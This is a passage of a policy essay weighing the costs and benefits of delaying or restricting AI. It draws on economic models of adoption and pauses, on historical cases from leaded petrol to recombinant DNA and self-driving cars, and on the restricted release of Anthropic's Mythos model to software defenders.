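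The United States is now trying to license reactors faster. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 required the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to review applications more efficiently. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Commission to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months and to revise its rules by November 2026. He also told it to reconsider the assumption that even the smallest dose of radiation adds some risk, which could relax the safety standard as well as speed up decisions. Another order lets some test reactors operate with permission from the Department of Energy instead of a licence from the Commission. The department also promotes nuclear power, and Congress had separated promotion from licensing in 1974. In December 2025 the Commission's staff finished their safety review of TerraPower's planned reactor in Wyoming in 18 months instead of the 27 they had expected. The Commission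 can therefore work faster, but it will take years to learn whether faster reviews miss more faults.

### Which results could apply to AI

In most of these medical studies, the people a drug might harm are also the people it might help. That is why Gieringer wanted the FDA to put warnings on unapproved drugs instead of banning them, and why the Competitive Enterprise Institute would let doctors prescribe them. A dying patient can reasonably accept a risk that a healthy one would refuse. But a warning label on an AI model wouldn't protect a hospital from a hacker who used the model, because the hospital never agreed to the risk.

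Harm to outsiders can reverse the result of the drug-trial example. If approving a useless drug for pancreatic cancer did more than about seven times as much harm per patient as the example assumes, the 2.5% limit would be better than the looser one. Drugs rarely do that much damage to people who don't take them, but an AI model that helped somebody spread a dangerous virus could do far more. Urgent need is therefore a much weaker reason to accept more false approvals for AI models with such abilities than for cancer drugs.

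The studies of Japan and Germany show that a refusal can harm bystanders too. People who had no say in energy policy breathed the smoke from German coal plants. Similarly, a hospital might be more exposed to attack if a regulator held back a model that could find flaws in the hospital's software. Before refusing a model, an AI regulator would need to ask what people would use instead and whether that is any safer.

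Rogers's results give some support to relaxing the rules for AI products once people understand them well. He estimated that lighter rules made devices less safe until the type of device was about 30 years old, or 63 years old if the FDA stopped reviewing it altogether. Those ages can't be applied directly to software, but they give little support for exempting frontier models, which developers replace within months. The thalidomide case is also less reassuring for AI than for drugs. Kelsey could wait for news from Europe, but a developer can release a model in most of the world on the same day, which leaves countries no time to learn from each other's mistakes.

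## When delay is worth its cost in economic theory

A government that regulates a new technology early has to guess at its harms, and one that waits for evidence may find that people already depend on the technology. David Collingridge described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) gives the example of chatbots, which secondary schools may be unable to give up even if they turn out to harm learning. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) adds that by the time a harm appears, developers may have gone so far with one way of building AI that they have no safer design ready.

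Delay can help if somebody learns something in the meantime. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed why this matters most for irreversible decisions. Suppose a company wants to build on a wetland. The project is equally likely to bring society a gain of 30 or, if the wetland turns out to be valuable, a loss of 10. Building now gives an average gain of 10. If a year's study would settle the question and the delay costs 2, the company can wait and build only in the good case, for an average gain of 13. Waiting is therefore better, even though building now also brings a gain on average. If the company could restore the wetland at no cost, it could build now and correct any mistake later.

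### Why Acemoglu and Lensman favour gradual adoption

Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, economists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, apply this reasoning to a whole economy. In their model, each sector can use an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new technology may eventually cause a disaster, such as AI-aided cyberattacks that disrupt production in many industries. After a disaster, every sector still using the new technology suffers damage each year. Those sectors would like to switch back to the old one, but some can't.

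Nobody knows at the start whether a technology will cause a disaster, but each year without one makes it slightly less likely that it will. In one numerical example, the initial chance is 20%, and a dangerous technology takes 20 years on average to cause a disaster. Out of 100 such technologies, 20 would be dangerous, and about 13 of those would have caused a disaster within 20 years. About 7 of the remaining 87 would still be dangerous, so the chance for any one of them would have fallen to about 8%.

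A sector should adopt the new technology before any disaster if

N − O > μλη × [O/(ρ − g_O) + (d − 1)N/(ρ − g_N)]

Here N and O are the sector's yearly outputs with the new and old technologies, and g_N and g_O are the growth rates of those outputs. μ is the current belief that a disaster is coming, λ is the yearly chance that it arrives if it is coming, and η is the chance that the sector can't switch back. The damage is d times the new technology's output, and ρ is the rate at which people discount the future.

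The left side is the sector's extra output this year. The right side is the chance that a disaster traps the sector this year, multiplied by the present value of what it would then lose. That loss includes the old technology's output, which the sector could otherwise have returned to, and the amount by which the damage exceeds the new technology's output.

In year 20 of their example, the old technology produces 100 and the new one 112.7, so the gain from adopting is 12.7. The chance of being trapped that year is 8.4% × 5% × 50%, or about 0.21%. If the damage would equal a sector's output, the expected loss is about 10.5, so the sector should adopt. If the damage would be twice its output, the expected loss is about 27.5, so it should wait.

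Adoption is gradual because sectors differ in how much damage they could suffer. The safest adopt first, and others follow as the fear of a disaster fades. In the example, damage ranges from one to five times output, the old technology grows at 2% a year, and the discount rate is 4%. Acemoglu and Lensman's formula then gives these results:

| Years without a disaster | Belief that one is coming | Sectors using the new technology if it grows 2.6% a year | Sectors using it if it grows 3.8% a year |
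|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |

The faster technology is slightly more widespread at first, because it soon produces much more than the old one, but it then spreads more slowly. The damage it can do grows with its abilities, so a trapped sector's losses also grow faster. A yearly loss that starts at $1 has a present value of $71 if it grows at 2.6%, and $500 if it grows at 3.8%. Most of the technology's benefits also lie far in the future, so a short delay gives up little of their total value.

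This surprising result holds only if the damage is large compared with the technology's output and grows as the technology improves. If the damage is smaller than output, or stays fixed, faster growth is a reason for faster adoption. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) show the fixed-damage case in their *Online Appendix*, though they think many of the feared harms from AI would grow with its abilities. The abstract of their 2023 draft left out the condition about the size of the damage, but the published abstract includes it.

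The result also depends heavily on the discount rate, because the 3.8% growth rate is so close to the 4% discount rate. If the discount rate is 5% and everything else is unchanged, the formula implies that every sector will be using the faster technology after about 32 years and the slower one after about 36. The general case for gradual adoption is therefore more convincing than the claim that faster progress calls for more delay.

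Companies left to themselves would adopt the technology too early, because they would bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman propose a tax equal to the expected damage that each company ignores. In year 20, a sector whose damage would be four times its output, half of it borne by others, would pay about 30% of its output. A government that knew too little to set a separate tax for each sector could instead ban the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk had fallen far enough. A single tax rate for everyone couldn't delay adoption in the right sectors, because the first companies to adopt would be those that would bear the least damage themselves. A social media company, for example, might profit from disinformation that was disastrous for democracy.

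### What changes if people discover harm only through use

In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, the estimated probability of a disaster falls by more than half over about 18 years, even though no sector adopts the slower technology in that time. The example therefore assumes that people can discover the danger without using the technology widely. Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, calls this "lab learning". He thinks it suits products such as medicines, which work much the same way in a trial as in ordinary use. It suits AI less well when the harm depends on how people respond. A laboratory study might show that chatbots make it easier to cheat on school tests, but not whether pupils eventually learn more from personal tutoring.

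Gans compares both kinds of learning over two periods. Suppose that using AI everywhere brings a benefit of 1 in each period, but there is a 25% chance that AI is harmful, in which case it also causes damage of 4. The average net benefit of full use for one period is then 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × (1 − 4) = 0. Partial use also breaks even, so the best level of use in the first period, x, depends only on how it affects the second.

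If people discover harm through use, the chance of discovering it equals x. Suppose first that they can also stop using AI. In the second period, there are three possibilities:

- AI is safe (a 75% chance), and full use brings 1.
- AI is harmful and people have found out (a chance of 0.25x), so they stop and lose nothing more.
- AI is harmful and nobody knows (a chance of 0.25(1 − x)), so full use brings a loss of 3.

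The average is 0.75 − 0.75(1 − x), or 0.75x. This is highest when x = 1, so everyone should use AI at once.

If people who have adopted AI cannot stop using it, discovering the harm no longer prevents all of the later loss. Those people still lose 3x, which lowers the average by 0.25x × 3x, or 0.75x². The total becomes 0.75x(1 − x). It is zero at x = 0, because nobody learns anything, and at x = 1, because everyone has already adopted AI and cannot act on the discovery. The best choice is x = ½.

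Now suppose that researchers discover harm in the laboratory with a fixed probability s, however many people use AI. If adoption is irreversible, the second-period average is 0.75 − 0.75(1 − s) − 0.75sx, or 0.75s(1 − x). People learn nothing from early use, and those who adopt early cannot stop, so the best choice is x = 0. If people can stop, the average is 0.75s for any x.

| How people discover harm | Best first-period use if people can stop | Best first-period use if they can't |
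|---|---|---|
| Through use | Everyone | Half |
| By waiting for research | Makes no difference | Nobody |

The same technology, with the same chance of harm, can therefore justify anything from immediate adoption to a complete delay. The example is deliberately balanced, so that AI is neither a good nor a bad bet at the start. For other cases, let b be the benefit, d the damage, μ the chance of harm and δ the weight people put on the second period. If people discover harm through use and can stop, full use is worthwhile when b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b is above zero, which means

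μ < (1 + δ)b/(d + δb)

With b = 1, d = 4 and δ = 0.9, the limit is about 39%. Between 25% and 39%, society should accept an average loss in the first period for the sake of what it learns. Gans's January 2024 draft has a minus sign in the denominator, which would raise the limit to 61%. That can't be right, because at a 50% chance of harm, full use would lose 1 in the first period and gain only 0.45 in the second. The draft's general formula for irreversible use doesn't follow from its own payoffs either. They give

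x = ½ + (b − μd)/(2δμ(d − b))

as long as the result lies between 0 and 1 and early use is worthwhile at all. With δ = 0.9, the best level of use rises from half to about 69% if the chance of harm is 20%, and falls to zero if it is 30%. These slips don't affect Gans's main argument, which Gans (2025) repeats in the published version.

Waiting for research is also less attractive if the research is likely to miss a harm. If irreversible AI has a 20% chance of causing harm, each period of delay gives up an expected benefit of 0.2. Delay is then worthwhile only if the researchers have more than about a 37% chance of discovering a harm that exists.

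Gans's assumption that learning rises in proportion to use is as debatable as Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption that it doesn't depend on use at all. A careful trial with a few thousand people can reveal most common harms. In the irreversible example, suppose that giving AI to 10% of people had an 80% chance of revealing the harm. The second-period average would be 0.75 × 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.54. If half of people were given AI, the average would be at most 0.375, even if the harm was certain to be revealed. Small trials are therefore better than either a ban or a rapid release when harms are common enough to show up in them.

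Gans (2024) similarly argues in *The Right Way to Regulate AI* for small experiments while the damage can still be limited, since AI's harms will probably be hard to reverse. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) recommend that a regulator either allow immediate release or require a controlled trial, then use any trial's results to decide whether to release or withdraw the system. They think taxes alone would fail because a regulator can't observe how dangerous a developer believes its own system to be. Acemoglu and Lensman also accept that early use might help people learn, and suggest later research on experiments in a few sectors.

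These arguments don't justify learning about AI's risks by using it if the first sign of harm could be a catastrophe. Gans is mainly concerned with job losses, misinformation and threats to computer security, which are harms that people could survive and study.

### Who loses time when a developer withholds a model

Withholding a model whose weights would otherwise be public can delay defenders longer than attackers. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) compares how long each group would take to find a substitute, for example by stealing a model, training one on a rival model's answers or using a foreign one. In its illustrative figures, the average delay is about 1.05 years for sophisticated attackers and 1.43 years for ordinary defenders, such as the volunteers who maintain free software.

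With those figures, after a year of withholding, attackers would have a 61% chance of having found a substitute and defenders 50%. Immediate release would have raised both chances to 100%, so it would have helped defenders more. But it would also have helped casual criminals, who have few other ways to get such a model. If defenders found substitutes faster than attackers, release would mainly help attackers.

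A developer could give selected defenders a head start, as Anthropic did with Mythos. This works only if the defenders finish protecting their systems before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders need about five months on average and attackers about a year, a one-year head start succeeds about 70% of the time. If defenders need two years and attackers three months, it succeeds 11% of the time, and a longer head start hardly helps.

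Commey compared four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Open release with safeguards was best in 44% of them, a head start for defenders in 31%, permanently controlled access in 18%, and open release with few safeguards in 7%. These percentages depend on the ranges he chose, so they are not the odds that each policy is right. When he widened the ranges, controlled access was best in 32% of cases, almost as often as open release with safeguards. He also assigned a fixed value to the harm from copies that nobody can recall. A government that thinks this harm could be catastrophic would have good reason to prefer controlled access even if attackers found substitutes quickly.

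### How much safety a pause can buy

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks whether a government can promise both to keep the risk of catastrophe below a monthly limit and to delay AI by no more than a year, which represents a lead over a rival. (Li Gan, of Texas A&M University, is a different economist from Gans.) Whether a year is long enough depends on how much safety research reduces the danger, which nobody has measured.

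Gan takes his main figures from the AI Futures Project, whose forecasters imagine AI going from fully automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at nearly everything. At full speed, this takes 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. The final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as Gan's monthly limit allows, so researchers would have to halve its danger almost six times. If a company used all its computing power for safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months, or about 17 months in total. A year's delay would give the company 30 months instead of 18. But if safety research were less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, the company could not keep promises both to meet the limit and to delay by no more than a year.

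One strategy would keep both promises if safety research were at least 69% as productive as Gan assumes. The company spends the first year entirely on safety. Its computing power quadruples during that year, so it can then develop AI at the original pace with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and spend the rest on more safety research. At that 69% level, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%, but customers get nothing for 30 months and lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years. If research is as productive as Gan assumes, the company can keep both promises while customers lose only about 4%.

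Gan also works out when an extra month of safety research is worthwhile. The extra month reduces the danger from all later models but exposes people to the current model for another month. At the start, the benefit is about 50 times the added danger. After nearly 16 of the 18 months, the added danger is larger, because the current model is already very dangerous and there is less later danger left to prevent. A later pause may be better if stronger models make safety research much more productive and earlier findings no longer apply to them, but it comes too late if the company has already exceeded the monthly limit.

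If safety research achieves nothing, slowing down can make matters worse. In Gan's example, a rule that limits computing power for development then raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because people are exposed to each dangerous model for longer. A year's pause at the start still lowers the chance by 4.7 points, but only because the company later has more computing power and gets through the dangerous stages faster. This result rests on the doubtful assumption that moving faster adds no danger.

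Gan presents these numbers as the consequences of the AI Futures Project's judgements, not as estimates. Other forecasters put the chance of catastrophe much lower. The useful part is his method for checking whether a promised pause is long enough for the safety work it is meant to allow.

### Weighing growth against extinction

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford University, asked in 2023 how long people should use an AI that makes them richer but might kill everyone. In his simplest example, the AI raises incomes by 10% a year and has a 1% chance of causing extinction each year. People can stop using it at any time and keep their gains. Jones values a year of life at about six times a year's consumption, so life today has a score of 6.

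How long it is worth continuing with AI depends on how much extra money improves a rich person's life. Suppose AI raises incomes by 10% a year but carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction. Suppose also that well-being starts at a score of 6, and that each 10% rise in income adds about 0.1, however rich people already are. The risk lowers the expected score by 1% a year, which is 0.06 at first. Continuing is worthwhile until the score reaches 10, when the yearly risk takes away as much as growth adds. That takes 40 years, by which time people are 55 times richer and have run a 33% risk of extinction.

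Now suppose that extra money matters less as people get richer, so that even unlimited wealth could raise the score only from 6 to 7. People should then stop after about four and a half years, with a total risk of about 4%. They would reject a one-time gamble on unlimited wealth if the chance of extinction was above one in seven. Jones also found that people should accept more risk if AI would help them live longer, because they would be weighing some deaths against others.

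*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares the risk of building superintelligence with the longer lives it could give people. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* made the danger widely known, now likens building it to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal", because everyone alive today will die without some great medical advance. If people have 40 years left on average and superintelligence could give them 1,400, launching it would raise their life expectancy as long as the chance that it killed everyone was below 97%. Bostrom does not call such a risk acceptable. His later models include other factors, including safety improving with time and extra years being worth less to people who already have many.

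Even on this view, some delay can be worthwhile. A little under 0.8% of the world's people die each year. If a year of safety work cut the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 19%, the chance of survival would rise from 80% to 81%, a proportional gain of about 1.25%. Waiting that year would save more of today's people than would die during the delay. Once another year of safety work would achieve less than about half as much, today's people would do better to go ahead. Bostrom tried a range of assumptions, and for many of them he favours moving quickly to very capable AI, then pausing briefly before deploying it fully. He warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

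All these calculations count only people alive now. If a trillion people might live in the future, a year's delay that cut the chance of extinction by just 0.01 percentage points would save 100 million of them on average, more than the roughly 60 million people who die in a year. In the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says that he set this wider view aside and that it matters for deciding which timing is best overall. A critic in a discussion of the paper expected people to quote its surgery comparison in favour of speed anyway. In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström reads the paper as a case for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

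### Rivals, idle pauses and unequal losses

Acemoglu and Lensman, Gans, Jones and Bostrom all ask what a single decision-maker should do for everybody. A country that waits while others go ahead faces a different choice. If the harm stays within borders, as with chatbots in schools, the country can learn from other people's mistakes, much as Americans learned about thalidomide from Europe. If the harm is an engineered virus, the country may suffer it anyway and also miss AI's benefits. Gans allows for a rival only by fixing the length of the delay. In 2016, Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman published a model of a race in which each AI developer could move faster by neglecting safety. The danger grew as developers learned more about one another's progress, because a developer that knew the race was close had more reason to take risks.

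Finding no evidence of harm during a pause is reassuring only if someone has looked for it. If nobody does research during the pause, the laboratory's chance of discovering harm in Gans's example is zero. A technology with a 20% chance of harm is then as risky after the pause as before it, and society has lost the average benefit of 0.2 without gaining anything. The open letter that called for a six-month pause in 2023 asked developers to spend the time agreeing on safety rules and having outside experts check them. Without a requirement like this, a company could comply with a pause by only serving its existing customers, which is one of the cases Gans considers.

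Adding up gains and losses also hides who gets them. Acemoglu and Lensman treat the public as one household, so a gain to a software company's shareholders cancels out equal harm to a hospital's patients. The gains also depend on age. Suppose AI would either kill everyone or add 20 years to every life. A patient with five years left would gain on average if the risk of death was below 80%, but somebody with 60 years left would gain only if it was below 25%. A government that used the average would impose too much risk on the young and too much delay on the dying. Leaving the choice to the people who build AI would not solve this, since *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) finds that people who care only about their own survival should take bigger gambles than would be rational for humanity as a whole.

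## What past technologies and recent AI releases show about delay

Economic models of delay depend on guesses about how soon people discover a harm and whether they can then stop. Past technologies provide some real figures, both from cases where companies sold a product widely long before governments regulated it and from cases where scientists, officials or developers held a technology back.

### Leaded petrol

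In February 1923 a filling station in Dayton, Ohio, sold the first petrol containing tetraethyl lead, which General Motors had found stopped engines from knocking. Doctors had known for centuries that lead was poisonous. In October 1924 five workers making the additive at a New Jersey refinery died, some after violent delusions, and several cities and states banned leaded petrol.

The makers suspended sales in May 1925 while a committee appointed by the US Surgeon General studied the danger. The committee had about seven months. It examined 252 men, including drivers and garage workers, and reported in January 1926 that it saw no good grounds for a ban. It also warned that years of wider use might cause slower and less obvious illness, and asked for publicly funded research to continue. The government did not fund any, and for the next four decades industry-funded scientists did most of the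 research.

Sales of leaded petrol had stopped for about a year, but a seven-month study of adult men could hardly have detected slow damage to children. American regulators began reducing the lead in petrol in the 1970s and banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996, 71 years after the Surgeon General's inquiry began. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022), in *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood*, estimated that more than 170 million living Americans had high lead levels as young children. Duke University's *Lead Exposure in Last Century Shrank IQ Scores of Half of Americans* explains that they combined blood tests with records of petrol use and population. They estimated a total loss of 824 million IQ points, an average of 2.6 points per person according to KFF Health News' *Exposure to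 Lead in Gas as Kids Dulled IQ*. In later work, described in Duke Today's *20th Century Lead Exposure Damaged American Mental Health* (2024), the researchers also linked the exposure to more depression and anxiety.

These totals are rough. National blood surveys began only in the 1970s, so the researchers had to infer earlier children's exposure from petrol use, and some of the lead came from paint and pipes. But the harm clearly lasted. Average lead levels in Americans' blood fell by more than three-quarters between the late 1970s and about 1990, but people who had grown up before then did not get the lost points back. Waiting in 1926 would have delayed gains in engine efficiency, but engineers already knew that mixing alcohol into petrol also reduced knocking.

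### Facebook and the later age limits

Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and spread in batches to hundreds of other American colleges. In 2022 the economists Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin used this gradual spread to measure its effect on students' mental health. Using a long-running survey of students' health, they compared the change at colleges that had just got Facebook with the change over the same period at colleges still waiting for it. They estimated that Facebook's arrival worsened students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, which they put at about a fifth of the effect of losing a job. They thought the main reason was that students compared themselves unfavourably with others.

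This is unusually good evidence, because the colleges that got Facebook later show what would have happened without it. However, it concerns a simple website for college students, so we can infer little from it about how today's video feeds affect 13-year-olds. Facebook staggered the launch for business reasons, not as a trial. Nobody analysed the results in time to affect the next stage, and in September 2006 Facebook opened to anyone aged 13 or over.

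Some of the harm from social media goes away when people stop using it. In a 2018 experiment, Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid randomly chosen users to leave Facebook for four weeks, and those users became slightly happier. But people find it hard to leave when others stay. In 2023, Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues asked American college students how much money they would need to give up TikTok for four weeks. On average, the students wanted $59 if everyone else stayed, but would have paid $28 to have all the students at their college leave, themselves included. A technology can therefore be hard to undo even when each person is free to stop using it.

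Australia has tried to solve this by making a whole age group leave together. Since December 2025, it has required the large platforms to keep under-16s from holding accounts. In January 2026, the government said companies had closed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. This shows that a country can still act after 19 years, but the number of accounts doesn't measure whether children are better off.

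### How often the alarm was false

Leaded petrol is one of the cases in the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, a collection mostly about dangers that governments ignored. A list compiled in hindsight does not show how often governments restrict something harmless. To find such cases, Hansen and Tickner searched the literature and interviewed experts for *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the same collection. They found 88 alleged examples.

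Four of the 88 alleged false alarms held up. In 1976 the United States began vaccinating its whole population against a swine flu that never spread. In 1977 it required a cancer warning on saccharin, which causes bladder tumours in rats by a mechanism that does not seem to matter in humans. For years its regulators were reluctant to approve irradiated food, which later reviews found safe to eat. In 1971 it planted extra maize against a crop disease that turned out to be much milder than it had been the year before. About a third of the 88 cases were real dangers, and the evidence on about another third was still unsettled. In most of the others, governments had never imposed a rule, or the argument was about a trade-off between two real risks.

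The count is lower than critics of precaution would expect, especially since much of the list came from books written to expose needless scares. But Hansen and Tickner counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had acted and scientists were later highly confident that there was no danger. A ban on something probably harmless would count as unsettled, perhaps for decades. Products that firms dropped, or never developed, for fear of regulation would not appear at all. The list also leaves out precautions that nobody disputed. Four out of 88 is therefore not the chance that a precaution will prove unnecessary, and the chapter's conclusion that fear of false alarms is "misplaced" goes further than its evidence.

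The swine flu case shows how a false alarm can do harm. About 40 million Americans received the vaccine, and by mid-December 1976 officials had reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disease, including six deaths. One member of the government's advisory committee had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the flu reappeared. Others feared that they could not distribute it fast enough if the flu returned. With hindsight, stockpiling would have been better, because officials could have prepared without vaccinating 40 million people.

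### Genetic engineering and the Asilomar rules

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and put it into bacteria. Some worried that a laboratory bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and spread cancer. In July 1974 eleven scientists led by Paul Berg of Stanford University asked colleagues worldwide to put off two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new toxins or antibiotic resistance, and giving them DNA from animal viruses. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied.

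In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work under rules that matched the precautions to the estimated danger. Low-risk experiments needed only ordinary laboratory care. Riskier ones needed sealed rooms and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. Scientists were not to do the most dangerous experiments. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, turned these rules into detailed guidelines in 1976. A laboratory that broke them could lose its funding.

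Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin then led a team at the NIH that tested the fear by putting the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and giving the bacteria to mice. The mice almost never became infected, although they easily caught the virus itself. Other work showed that the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli* survived poorly in the human gut. The NIH relaxed its guidelines in 1979 and several times afterwards, and by the early 1980s it had exempted most ordinary experiments.

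The full pause lasted about seven months, and the stricter rules only a few years, but they did slow some research. In 1978 a Harvard team trying to make human insulin in bacteria had to travel to Porton Down, a British military laboratory, because the guidelines required such strict containment. Its rivals at Genentech and the City of Hope hospital built the gene chemically, a method the guidelines restricted less, and made human insulin first. American patients could buy the resulting insulin from 1982. Until then diabetics had insulin from pigs and cattle, so the delay probably caused few deaths.

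Nobody can show that the rules on recombinant DNA prevented an accident, since the danger turned out to be small. But they gave scientists time to find that out before thousands of laboratories adopted the method. AI developers would find a similar agreement harder to reach. In 1974 most of the researchers knew one another, depended on public grants and had little to sell. Even then the agreement did not include everyone, since the Soviet Union was starting a secret programme to use the same methods for weapons.

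### Waiting for near-perfect self-driving cars

In 2017 Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, simulated how waiting for very safe self-driving cars would affect road deaths. One policy allowed the cars on the road when they were 10% safer than an average human driver, while the alternatives waited until they were 75% or 90% safer. Across hundreds of possible futures, the early policy nearly always saved more lives, in some cases more than half a million over several decades.

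Most of the benefit of releasing self-driving cars early depends on the assumption that developers learn from having them on the road. If Americans have 37,000 road deaths a year and cars that are 10% safer do a tenth of the driving, those cars would save about 370 lives a year. But if the experience they gather brings forward by five years a time when cars that are 90% safer do half the driving, it would save about 83,000 lives in total. If developers could learn nearly as much from simulators and test drivers, early release would save far fewer lives. It might even delay the safer cars if early crashes turned the public against the technology.

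In October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi ran over her, stopped, and then dragged her about six metres while trying to pull over. California suspended Cruise's permits and said one reason was that the company had not at first disclosed the dragging. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024.

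Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, kept expanding. Its own researchers reported in 2025 that its cars had 85% fewer serious-injury crashes in 56.7 million driverless miles than human drivers would have had in the same places, though the margin of error was wide. About one person dies in a crash for every 80 million miles driven in the United States, so the study covered too few miles to show whether the cars prevented deaths. Ordinary use also revealed a fault that testing had missed. By December 2025 a school district in Austin, Texas, had recorded about 20 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing stopped school buses, and the company recalled its software.

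Waymo's record suggests that Kalra and Groves were right about the value of learning on real roads, though Waymo followed neither of the policies they compared. California issued permits in stages, first for cars with a human ready to take over, then for cars without one, then for carrying paying passengers, and it required reports of collisions. Waymo also began with a few cars in a few districts, which limited how many people a fault could injure before somebody noticed it.

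### What defenders did with Mythos

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic restricted its Claude Mythos Preview model to selected organisations so that they could use it to find and fix flaws in their software before attackers had anything similar. The scheme, called Project Glasswing, began with about 50 partners, and *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced around 150 more on 2 June. A week later Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. The restriction gave defenders nine weeks, not counting the time when the government forced Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline.

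Organisations with their own engineers used the time well. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by 22 May. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Anthropic model. Outsiders can't check most of the other partners' results, because companies often fix their own products without announcing it.

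Progress was much slower in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic itself scanned more than 1,000 such projects, and some maintainers asked the company to send reports more slowly. By 22 May it had reported 1,596 flaws to maintainers and knew of patches for 97, according to a notice quoted by Openwall (2026), a security project. Most of the reported flaws were therefore probably still unpatched when Fable 5 came out less than three weeks later.

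The number of flaws fixed since then is disputed. Anthropic (2026) says that by 2 November it had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 projects and maintainers had patched 629, or 12%. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck counted only 217 fixes and called the results "underwhelming". Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that 629 counts every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a patch, whether or not they answered the report, while 217 counts those marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger.

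The trend, as well as the total, depends on which count is used. Garrity found only 15 new fixes between early September and early November. But *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) had recorded Anthropic's broader count as 421, so that count rose by 208 over the same period. The broader count is the better measure of patches, though Anthropic admits that a patch may not yet have reached many users. The percentage is also low partly because Anthropic sent more than half of its reports after the summer.

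Garrity's other complaints are harder to answer. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude called 91.5% serious and the maintainers only 51.3%. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, had examined 34 of 45 reports from Anthropic. He found that 19 were not security flaws and confirmed six as minor. Anthropic says 94.2% of its findings were genuine, but that figure covers only the 6,376 that outside security firms had checked, and it includes real flaws that others had already reported. VulnCheck sells data on software flaws, which may explain the sharp tone of its articles, but Stenberg has no such interest.

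Garrity also noted that attackers had used only two of 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, and took this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. It could equally mean that defenders fixed the flaws in time.

The main obstacle was the shortage of people to check and repair flaws. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that the company had found more than 29,000 possible flaws by October and reviewed about 6,000. Maintainers patched about 23 a week between 22 May and 2 November. At that rate, they would need almost four years to patch the other 4,458 reported flaws, though some of those reports are wrong. A few more months of restricted access would have made little difference to this backlog unless somebody had also paid for more maintainers.

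### How soon others caught up

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it expected other companies to take six to 18 months to release a model with similar hacking abilities. OpenAI seemed to take less than a month. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company in two of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for Mythos Preview. No model before these two had completed it.

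Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found a larger gap after combining about 15 tests. It estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting known flaws (plausibly three to 13), and that GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. Some earlier comparisons had used a weaker, unfinished version of Mythos Preview, and others had used tests that were too easy for both models.

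Epoch AI was much less sure that Mythos Preview was better at finding flaws. Project Glasswing gave defenders up to $100 million in free use of Anthropic's models, so they may have found more flaws simply because they searched more. A researcher with early access told Insurance Journal (*Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated*, 2026) that AI had been finding "more bugs than we know what to do with" for months or years. If so, attackers could already use AI to find flaws, and the restriction only kept them from a better way of exploiting those flaws.

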